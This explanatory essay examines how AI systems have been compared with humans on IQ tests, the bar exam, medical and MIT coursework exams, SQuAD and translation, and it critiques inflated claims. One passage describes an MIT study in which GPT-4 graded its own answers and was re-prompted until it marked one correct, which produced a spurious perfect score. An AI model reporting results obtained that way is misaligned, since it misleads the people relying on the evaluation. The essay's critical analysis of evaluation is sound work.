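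The latest scores found are from September 2026 and appear in 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. Its title translates in part as "99.97 per cent of humans crushed". The article reports that TrackingAI tests more than 30 models every week and averages each model's last seven runs. In early 2024, some models had scored as low as 64, with about six correct answers, roughly what guessing would produce. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the image-reading version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered all 35 questions correctly in seven runs in a row.

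The perfect score is real, but the IQ of 151 is an extrapolation. Mensa Norway's test reports scores only up to 145. TrackingAI extends the scale, giving 148 for 34 correct answers and 151 for 35. The article's estimate that one person in 3,000 has an IQ that high is calculated from a bell curve, not from a count of test-takers. Test-makers would need a very large sample to check it. The American version of the children's test used in Chicago had a norm group of about 1,700, too few to expect even one child at that level.

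A fair objection to the earlier scores was that people had to interpret pictures while the models were given written descriptions of them. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), a chart of TrackingAI's results from June 2025, shows OpenAI's o3 in first place with 135, and the top ten models all worked from text. Image-reading versions scored as low as 60. The gap between text and image scores had narrowed by December 2025, when Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* gave GPT-5.2 Pro 147 from text and 135 from images. The objection no longer applies to the best models, since GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score from images.

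Contamination is a more persistent worry, because anyone can find the Mensa Norway puzzles online. Lott therefore wrote a second set of questions and kept them offline. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 got 136 on the public test but 116 on the private one. Jaš and Gams, in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in September 2025, when the best scores were about 140 on the public test and 125 on the private one. They also noticed that older models did relatively well on the public test, while nearly all the leaders on the private one were new, which fits their suggestion that some models had seen the public questions. The gap could also exist because the private test is harder, but outsiders cannot inspect it.

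Contamination cannot explain most of the rise, though, because scores on the private test have risen too. Taiwan's ETtoday reported in *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) that several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the private test in July 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 130. Jaš and Gams had extended the earlier trend in a straight line and forecast 140 on that test by June, which was close. They also forecast 170 on the public test by September, which was impossible because the maximum score is 151.

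Headlines have usually turned these results into claims about general intelligence. When OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 puzzles right in 2024, The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* described it as "Now Smarter than 9 out of 10 People". The test contains a single type of puzzle, so the result supported only the narrower claim that o1 was better than most people at that type.

### AI IQ

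The website AI IQ, created by the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, spread widely on social media in May 2026. It estimates models' IQs from their results on 12 existing AI benchmarks and does not give them an IQ test. As VentureBeat explains, the site sorts the benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, then averages the four scores equally to get the IQ. A model needs results in at least two of these areas, and the site fills in missing results in a way that lowers the model's score.

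Shea converts each benchmark score into an IQ using curves that he calibrated by hand, with lower maximum values for benchmarks that are easy or prone to contamination. These curves take the place of a norm group, so an AI IQ of 130 reflects Shea's judgement of how hard the benchmarks are and does not mean that the model outscored about 98 per cent of a sample of people. The site calls the human scale a metaphor, according to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*.

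In mid-May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score on AI IQ, about 136, followed by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 with 132. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 131 on AI IQ and 141 on TrackingAI at around the same time. Two human IQ tests could also differ by ten points, but psychologists could investigate the difference because both tests would have norms from samples of people. AI IQ also gives GPT-4 Turbo, from October 2023, a score of about 75. A person with that IQ would do worse than about 95 per cent of people on a test of general reasoning, but GPT-4 Turbo could write essays and working code, so the human scale probably makes it sound less capable than it was.

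Supporters say that a familiar scale helps people who would never read a table of benchmark results. One commentator quoted by VentureBeat found progress "much easier to understand" this way, and VentureBeat itself argues that comparing dozens of company tables would be worse. This is a good argument for a single index, especially for showing that one model is better than another or that models have improved, but a weaker one for calling the index an IQ. The research group Epoch AI publishes a combined index that covers only AI models. It gives o3 a score of 147, with a 90 per cent interval from about 145 to 149. The score looks like an IQ but does not compare o3 with people.

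Critics of AI IQ objected mainly that models' abilities are too uneven to sum up in one number. One pointed out that GPT-5.5 still failed half the time on ClockBench, though it had nearly reached the maximum score on a knowledge test that looks much harder. ConceptNet had the same problem, and averaging the scores does not solve it. Others complained that the site shows the shapes of its curves but does not publish the raw data or exact formulas, which makes the numbers hard to check.

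In May a critic cited ARC-AGI-3, a newer puzzle benchmark, as evidence that the scores were too generous. That criticism was outdated by November, when ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent. AI IQ's abstract score uses two older ARC-AGI benchmarks. *Results* lists the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5 per cent on the first of these, so it can no longer distinguish between them.

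### When a human test is still informative

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare giving AI human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

Their technical argument starts from a standard model of how people answer a test question:

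X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the score on question i, ξ is the ability that the test is meant to measure, α_i is a baseline for that question and ε_i is random error. The "loading", λ_i, is how strongly the answer depends on the ability. The question "What is a house?" may have a high loading among children, because those with greater verbal ability tend to define words better. For a program that looks up definitions, the loading could be close to zero, because the program would answer correctly whatever its wider ability. A test has "measurement invariance" if people and machines with the same ability would produce the same pattern of scores. If a test lacks it, a person and a machine with the same total score may differ in ability.

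Sühr and colleagues illustrate the danger with a personality questionnaire. Some of its questions are scored in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer every time can end up close to the human average. That would not work on the Mensa puzzles, where guessing gives a score of about 64, but the wider point also applies to intelligence tests. According to 网易, a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of the adult Wechsler test in March 2023 and got an IQ of 155, yet the chatbot could not name the father of Sebastian's children. A person with a verbal IQ of 155 would be very unlikely to miss that, so the score did not predict for ChatGPT what it would predict for a person.

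The slogan goes further than the argument. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can reveal useful information about the models' abilities, and that benchmarks can rank models. They object to treating the result as a measurement of a human trait. A human test can still be informative if the claim is limited to performance on its questions. For example, "GPT-5.6 did better than o3 on puzzles that Lott had kept offline" is a useful finding about progress, whether or not either model has an IQ.

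Subtest scores can be more useful than the total. ConceptNet's low Comprehension score correctly showed a weakness in explaining everyday events, which its IQ of 100 concealed. The UIC researchers had hoped to find such a weakness.

A human-style test is also more informative when the testers know what the system has practised. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained several systems on computer-generated puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests. Some of the test puzzles followed the same rules as the training puzzles and others followed different ones (World Economic Forum, 2018). For example, a system might practise counting shapes and then need to notice their positions. Comparing the scores on the two kinds of puzzle helps to distinguish reasoning from practice, which an ordinary IQ score cannot do. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that people gain understanding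 when they study for a test, while AI systems only get better at the test. The rising scores on Lott's private questions suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for closely related puzzles.

To justify the word "intelligence", researchers would have to show that a model's score predicts its performance on very different tasks, as IQ does to some extent for people. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but Sühr and colleagues caution that this may only reflect the models' size and the amount of training data. A score that reliably predicted useful work would still be worth having, even if it were not called intelligence.

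Human tests can also leave out abilities that matter in machines. An examiner normally asks a person each question only once, assuming that someone who can add two small numbers today can do it again tomorrow. Language models sometimes answer an easy question correctly and later get it wrong. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which repeats simple questions and varies them slightly to see whether a model stays correct, according to iClarified's *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (2026). A model from a company other than Google got the best score, 92.4 per cent, according to Rojas's *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026).

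## What did it show when GPT-4 passed the bar exam?

GPT-4's result showed that a language model could pass the exam that many American states set for new lawyers. The result did not support OpenAI's claim, made when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, that the model had outscored 90 per cent of the people who take the exam. That figure came from comparing GPT-4 with candidates in a February sitting, most of whom had failed the exam before.

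Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. In 2025, professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave OpenAI's o3 grades between B and A+ on eight final exams. That year, models also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whereas GPT-4 had come near the bottom in a contest for American school pupils. The bar exam claim still matters because researchers have examined it unusually closely.

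### Who ran the test

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4's score on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam at 298 out of 400, "around the top 10% of test takers". Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th percentile. GPT-4 did much worse on other tests in the same table, placing between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an English literature exam for school pupils and below the 5th percentile in programming contests.

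The real exam takes 12 hours over two days. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest from six essays and two "performance tests", in which candidates write a document such as a legal memo using only the facts and law that the examiners supply. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273.

Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, ran the simulation with two colleagues from the legal technology company Casetext. According to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023), Casetext had recently launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4, so it stood to gain from a good score. But the team published the model's essays and the marks it gave each one, so other lawyers can check both.

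The final version of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports a total score of 297: 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance tests. OpenAI's total includes one more point for multiple choice. GPT-4 answered 75.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68 per cent for recent human candidates. It did best on contracts, with 88.1 per cent, and did worse than people on constitutional law and torts.

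For the written questions, the researchers split each one into its parts, gave GPT-4 one part at a time and lightly edited the wording. Two members of the team, a law professor and a practising attorney, then agreed on marks by comparing the answers with "representative good answers" that state bars publish. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests, and most states treat 4 as a pass. Its worst mistakes included a wrong answer about which court could hear a case and confusion about the rule against perpetuities, a part of property law that many students also struggle with.

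### One score, four percentiles

OpenAI did not explain where the 90th percentile came from. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT who had a law degree, tried to find out. He explains in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. But a footnote in the first draft of Katz and Bommarito's paper mentioned a chart that was "generally available online". The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which had a similar exam until 2019. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

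States hold the exam in July and February, and many people who fail in July try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. The median February candidate in Illinois scored about 264 on the uniform scale, just below the state's current pass mark of 266, while the median July candidate scored about 282. Martínez found that GPT-4's score was at the 68th percentile on the most recent July chart.

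The July group still includes people retaking the exam, about 23 per cent of candidates nationally, and they score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Martínez therefore estimated how GPT-4 would compare with first-timers alone. Nobody publishes the spread of their scores, so he assumed a bell curve with an average, μ, of 287.6, twice the published first-time average for multiple choice. He then worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass rate:

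σ = (x − μ)/z

Here x is the pass mark, and z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the share of people equals the exam's failure rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6)/34, or about 0.3 standard deviations above the average of 287.6, which is the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who qualify as lawyers, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. On his bell curve, about 30 per cent of first-timers score below 270 and 62 per cent score below 298, which was GPT-4's score. GPT-4 therefore beats about 32 of every 70 first-timers who pass, or roughly 46 per cent. His results section gives the 45th percentile, but his abstract gives the 48th, which does not fit the calculation.

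| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written parts (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

All four rows describe the same GPT-4 answers. The third row shows how GPT-4 compared with law graduates, and the fourth shows how it compared with new lawyers. The first row has no obvious good use. OpenAI's claim therefore has an inference fault, because even if the score of 298 is correct, it does not support "top 10%" for candidates in general.

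Martínez calculated the 15th percentile after removing everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written parts. Candidates can pass with a lower written score if they do well enough on multiple choice, and including those who did would raise GPT-4's position. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* misreported the figure as GPT-4's position among people taking the exam for the first time, for whom the estimate was the 42nd percentile.

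Another problem with any percentile on this exam is that candidates only need to pass, and few employers care by how much. In an interview for NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compared them with recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and have little reason to train for six. Candidates' scores may therefore understate what they could do if a high score mattered.

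### The reply, and the marking of the essays

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters, for *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that they stood by the 90th percentile despite the criticism. They considered it conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. They also said the final version of their paper would correct misunderstandings in the public debate. Both sides agreed that any percentile is uncertain without official score distributions.

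The reply does not address the main objection, because lower essay marks would make the score of 297 conservative but would not make February candidates a suitable comparison. The pandemic may have lowered later scores, but Martínez's July chart also predates it. The final paper's abstract gives the score and the pass but no percentile. OpenAI declined to comment on the re-evaluation, according to Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?*.

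Martínez also checked the score itself. He repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6 per cent, almost exactly the original result. When simply asked to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent. With a detailed prompt that included worked examples, it got 79.5 per cent, enough for the 87th percentile among first-time test-takers on that half of the exam. The original test had therefore understated how well GPT-4 could do on multiple choice with a better prompt.

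Martínez could not confirm the essay marks in the same way. Official markers are trained, follow a detailed guide for each question and practise on 30 shared essays until their marks agree. They do not know whose work they are marking. Martínez points out that Katz and Bommarito's team used no such guide, reported no training as bar examiners and at first knew which answers came from GPT-4. The published "good" answers were a poor substitute for a marking guide because nobody outside the state bars knows what marks they received. If GPT-4's true written score were nine points lower, it would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-timers on the written parts.

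The team had acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official process. They said they had marked cautiously and that colleagues who saw a selection of the answers gave the same marks or higher. This makes a large error less likely but does not replace blind marking.

Nobody in the dispute denied that GPT-4 had passed. To fall below a pass mark of 270, it would have had to lose 28 of its 140 written points. If written points are proportional to the average mark, as the team seem to have assumed, its average would have had to be below 3.4 instead of 4.2. An error of that size is possible but unlikely, given that the same markers gave ChatGPT about 3.

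*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, reported the pass and also claimed that GPT-4 could "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". It gave the model's 75 per cent on the multiple-choice questions as its score for the whole exam.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

The pass would mean less if GPT-4 had seen the exam questions in its training data, a problem known as contamination. The best evidence that GPT-4 had memorised test questions comes from programming puzzles. Websites such as Codeforces have for years published problems with their release dates, and GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. If GPT-4 solves these problems by reasoning, it should do about as well on those published just after that cutoff as on similar ones published just before it.

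GPT-4 did far worse on Codeforces programming problems published after September 2021 than on older ones. The engineer Horace He found that it solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that it regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access. A broader evaluation, *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), also found that its performance fell steeply on problems from after September 2021.

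Newer problems might be harder than older ones with the same difficulty label. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) tested this by counting how often the names of about 8,000 Codeforces problems appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For problems published before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those whose names appeared more often, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty. There was no such link for later problems. Greater difficulty alone would not explain why the link disappeared, though the researchers could not rule out every other cause. On Project Euler, a site for mathematical puzzles, GPT-4 solved none of the roughly 70 problems published after the cutoff.

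These findings do not show that GPT-4 had seen the bar exam. They do not even undermine OpenAI's own Codeforces figure, because the company tested GPT-4 on recent contests, which is why the model scored below the 5th percentile. OpenAI reported no contamination for the bar exam after searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. Narayanan and Kapoor call this method superficial because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed.

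The date of the questions is better evidence. The essays and performance tests came from July 2022, ten months after GPT-4's training cutoff, although OpenAI acknowledges that the model saw a small amount of later data. The multiple-choice questions were older, but their publisher sells them instead of posting them freely. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* wrongly dated every section to July 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected contamination in most of OpenAI's exam results but thought the bar exam was probably an exception.

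Contamination remains a problem for newer models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes testing models from three companies for knowledge of a popular programming benchmark. All of them could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions, sometimes word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

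### Two other exam claims

The British company Babylon Health made a similar claim about doctors in June 2018, when it announced that its medical chatbot had scored 81 per cent on questions from the exam that British trainees must pass to become general practitioners (GPs). The announcement, which appears in Scientific Computing World's *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*, compared this with an "average pass mark" of 72 per cent over five years.

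A pass mark is the lowest score that passes, so the typical successful candidate scores higher. Bloomberg's *What's Up, Doc?* reported that 72 per cent was the score trainees needed to pass. Pulse Today's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is 'on par' with GPs* presented it as the average mark for real doctors, and Reuters' *Feeling poorly?* (2018) reported that Babylon's system could outperform "most physicians". The exam result doesn't support either of these last two claims without the candidates' actual average.

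Babylon had not used a real exam paper either. It had put together revision questions from public sources and commercial study guides. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, told Pulse Today that revision questions do not necessarily represent the range or standard of real exam questions, and called the comparison with candidates "dubious".

The company also tested its system alongside seven doctors on 100 invented cases, with other GPs playing the patients. Its press release reported 80 per cent accuracy for the system and 64 to 94 per cent for the doctors, which makes the system look about average. The company's own paper, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), reports that the doctors listed the right condition among their possible diagnoses 83.9 per cent of the time on average, and that six of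 the seven did so more often than the system. The bottom of the range came from one doctor, who scored 64.1 per cent.

The system did better on other measures. Its lists contained about the same share of relevant conditions as the doctors' lists, and an independent judge rated its advice on how urgently to seek care as safe in 97.0 per cent of cases, compared with 93.1 per cent for the doctors. But every case involved a condition the system already covered, and none involved children, pregnancy or skin complaints. *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018), praised Babylon for describing its methods but suggested that patients might get a worse service from the chatbot than from a GP, according to Management in Practice.

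A claim about the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collapsed much faster. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, posted in June 2023, drew on 4,550 questions from the coursework and exams for MIT's degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. It reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompts, correctly answered every question in a test set that excluded questions with images.

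Within days, three MIT students examined the data and code and found that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so a perfect score should have been impossible. GPT-4 had marked its own answers using the official solutions. Whenever it marked an answer wrong, the software tried another prompt, stopping only when GPT-4 marked an answer right. Anyone could get full marks on a four-option question by guessing until an answer is marked right. Some prompts also contained worked examples nearly identical to the question. The researchers withdrew the paper.

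This was a measurement fault because the score itself was wrong. Automatic marking is least reliable when the answer is an argument, though it is tempting when a test has thousands of answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of language models taking a Polish legal exam, concludes that human examiners are still essential for judging legal reasoning.

### Why a licence exam may not work for a model

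A bar exam can be a reasonable test for people because it doesn't have to test every skill a lawyer needs. Someone who takes it has usually spent seven years at university and law school. A candidate who can explain the rules of evidence has probably also learned to read a long document carefully, notice that a client has left something out, and ask for help with problems they can't handle alone. A model with the same score may not have these other skills, just as an IQ score may not predict the same things for a model as for a person.

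Narayanan and Kapoor add that professional exams give too much weight to knowledge of the subject, which is what language models are best at. Bar exam questions also resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so a model that has read thousands of practice questions can do well with shallower reasoning than a person would need. Human candidates may not bring books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 had absorbed so much legal text in training that it was in effect taking an open-book exam.

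The performance tests are the best evidence that the result had some bearing on legal work. Candidates write a document that a junior lawyer might write, using materials that contain all the law they need. The materials are set in an imaginary state whose rules may differ from real ones. Katz and his colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle because it would have to ignore what it had learned in training, but it mostly kept to the materials and got the same average mark as on the essays. The marking was as uncertain as it was for the essays.

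Martínez acknowledges that the exam is also an imperfect test of human lawyers. It covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and it uses multiple-choice questions, which are not part of legal practice. States can accept these limits because they also require a law degree.

### Testing the work itself

Researchers have since built tests from the work that people are paid to do. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI says that experts wrote the tasks privately to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training, and that trained reviewers judged each piece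 of work as a whole.

In the first results, the graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI had reported about 71 per cent for its own GPT-5.2. These figures measure performance at work much more directly than a bar exam score does. But each task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and a model did not have to find out what the client wanted or revise its work after a complaint.

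The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tested AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos and computer games. The average project had taken a person almost 29 hours. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on only 2.5 per cent of projects.

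The two results are compatible because the Remote Labor Index has longer projects and much more design work, and one corrupted file or unfinished video can make a whole project unacceptable. A model that writes an excellent brief may still be unable to deliver a working game. Both sets of scores come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to the abilities of late 2026 systems.

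## Which humans was the machine compared with?

Researchers often compared machines with people they could recruit cheaply, such as crowd workers earning about six cents an answer, or with experts working under rules they would not follow at work, such as doctors who had agreed not to open a textbook. With different people, or the same people working normally, some of the machines' wins would have been draws or losses, while others would have remained wins.

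The bar exam had thousands of real candidates to compare with, although OpenAI's percentile came from the wrong sitting. Most benchmarks have no such group, so somebody has to create the human score.

### A lead of thirteen questions

In January 2018 Microsoft and the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba announced that their systems had beaten the human score on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each question is about a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer is always a run of words from that paragraph. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, quoted a company scientist on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Microsoft's *News & features* page more modestly described an AI that could answer questions about a document "as well as a person". Fortune magazine's headline was *Computer AI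 Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

The human score was 82.304 per cent, Alibaba's was 82.440 and Microsoft's was 82.650. The test had 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's system got 13 more right than the humans, and Microsoft's got 33 more. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, several times Alibaba's lead. Fortune reported that the system had answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, most of which developers use for training.

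The human score on the SQuAD reading test came from the same crowd workers who supplied the correct answers. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe paying workers in the United States and Canada $9 an hour to mark the shortest piece of text that answered each question, at a recommended pace of 24 seconds per question. The researchers collected at least three answers to each question, treated the second as the human attempt and counted the others as correct. The human score is therefore how often one worker chose the same words as another. A system could match any of the answers, including the second, so it had one more answer to match than the human did.

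The headlines also depended on the stricter of SQuAD's two scoring rules. "Exact match" gives no credit unless the words are identical, apart from punctuation and articles. The other rule, F1, gives credit for overlap. Suppose the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a worker marks only "monsoon trough". Both of the worker's words are in the accepted answer, so precision, P, is 1. They make up two of its four words (leaving out "the"), so recall, R, is 0.5. The formula is

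F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

which gives 0.67, while exact match gives zero. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most human "errors" were of this kind and did not reflect real disagreement about the answer. A system can learn from more than 87,000 training questions how much detail an answer usually includes, whereas the workers received no feedback. On F1, people were still ahead in January 2018. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the first system to pass the human F1 score of 91.2 to September 2018, though it wrongly describes the human test as multiple-choice.

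Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) rejected the headlines within two weeks. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg told the fact-checkers that the human evaluation was there "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities". In one example, a worker gave "Edinburgh" as the home of the Scottish Parliament and lost the point because two others had marked "Scottish Parliament building".

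Several teams have measured human performance on SQuAD in other ways. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival benchmark, reports a much lower human score from a different method. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took a majority vote of three crowd workers. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran the most thorough re-test, in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Junior members of the team practised on 500 questions, checking their answers as they went, then answered about 1,000 more.

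| Study | Who answered | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *NewsQA* | People scored by a different method | 80.7 |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues, first version of the test | One crowd worker, scored against the others | 86.8 |
| Second version, used in 2018 | One crowd worker, scored against the others | 91.2 |
| Jia and Liang | Majority vote of three crowd workers | 92.6 |
| Miller and colleagues | Researchers who had practised | 95.1 |

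The teams used different batches of questions, so small differences in the table may mean little. But the gap between the second version's 91.2 and the researchers' 95.1 is large enough that the 2018 systems would have clearly lost to practised readers. The best system in the re-test, XLNet from 2019, also scored 95.1, so by then a claim of human-level performance on SQuAD's own questions was justified.

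The comparison did not hold for reading in general. When Miller and colleagues wrote new questions in the same way about Amazon product reviews, the researchers' score fell by 3 points to 92.1, while XLNet's fell by more than 13 to 81.7. Jia and Liang had found a similar weakness in 2017 by adding a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in one Super Bowl, but switched to "Jeff Dean" when the added sentence mentioned that name in connection with a different game. Across 16 systems, the average F1 fell from 75 to 36. People's score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, or to 89.2 in a milder version that did not pick the most damaging sentence for each reader.

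### Translators and whole documents

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. That criterion is easier to meet in a small study, as with the Finnish Turing test, but Microsoft collected many ratings.

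The weakness here was more in the judges than in the human translators. Professional translators produced the human versions, but bilingual crowd workers rated the translations one sentence at a time. Someone who sees each sentence alone won't notice that an app's name has been translated three different ways in the same article.

Microsoft published its translations, so other researchers could repeat the comparison. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators whether the machine or the human translation conveyed the meaning more accurately. When the translators compared single sentences, they preferred the machine in 50 per cent of cases and the human in 41 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. When they compared whole documents, they preferred the human in 52 per cent and the machine in 37 per cent. The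 document result comes from only about 200 judgements, which is enough to count against parity but not to measure the gap precisely.

Context explains only part of the difference, because the professionals found the human English more fluent even in single sentences, by 51 per cent to 32 per cent. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) reported that half of Microsoft's test articles had first appeared in English and been translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier to translate back. On articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better, and professional judges saw the difference more clearly than non-experts did.

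Microsoft's claim was accurate under its own definition, so the error was in what people inferred from it. Crowd workers reading isolated sentences had judged the system to be at parity with humans. These results are a poor guide to current language models, which can translate a whole document at once.

### Doctors without books

On 30 June 2025 Microsoft announced a diagnostic system that had solved difficult medical cases at more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, an interactive exercise based on 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or system sees a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price, and gives a final diagnosis. One language model supplies the findings and another marks the diagnosis.

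Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 20 per cent. Microsoft's software, which makes a language model act as a panel of doctors with different roles, scored 80 per cent using OpenAI's o3 and spent about a fifth less on tests than the doctors. At a more expensive setting, it scored 85.5 per cent, the basis for the claim of "more than four times", but spent over twice as much as the doctors.

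The researchers had asked the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other sources of medical information. Microsoft's announcement disclosed this and defended it as a fair test of unaided human ability. That is a reasonable aim, but the language model was in effect taking an open-book test, as GPT-4 was in the bar exam, while the doctors were not.

The doctors were also generalists, 17 of them in primary care. The journal chooses these cases because they are hard, and a family doctor would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The test included no healthy patients, so it could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

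An earlier Google study shows how much reference material can help. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) gave 20 clinicians cases from the same journal and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. The clinicians' lists included the right diagnosis in about 36 per cent of cases when they worked unaided and 44 per cent when they could search. The lists from Google's model alone included it in 59 per cent. The format was easier than Microsoft's, so the gain from searching does not carry over directly, but it suggests that reference material would have narrowed Microsoft's 60-point gap without closing it. Specialists might have narrowed it further, but Microsoft did not test them.

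### Small groups and easy opponents

Reviews of this research suggest that such weaknesses are common. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2020) examined 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with doctors at reading medical images. The median study had four experts on the human side, few enough for one unusually weak or strong reader to decide the comparison. Only nine studies were prospective, meaning they collected cases after the study began, and only six took place in a real clinical setting. Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts stated that the AI was at least as good as the clinicians.

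Language benchmarks often give people and machines different questions. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that the best systems outscored people on six of eight popular benchmarks. They examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, more closely. For most tasks, people had answered a random sample of 100 questions while systems answered the whole test. On BoolQ, where the sample was 3 per cent of the test, people scored 89.0 and the best system listed scored 92.4. A score from 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the people may not have been behind.

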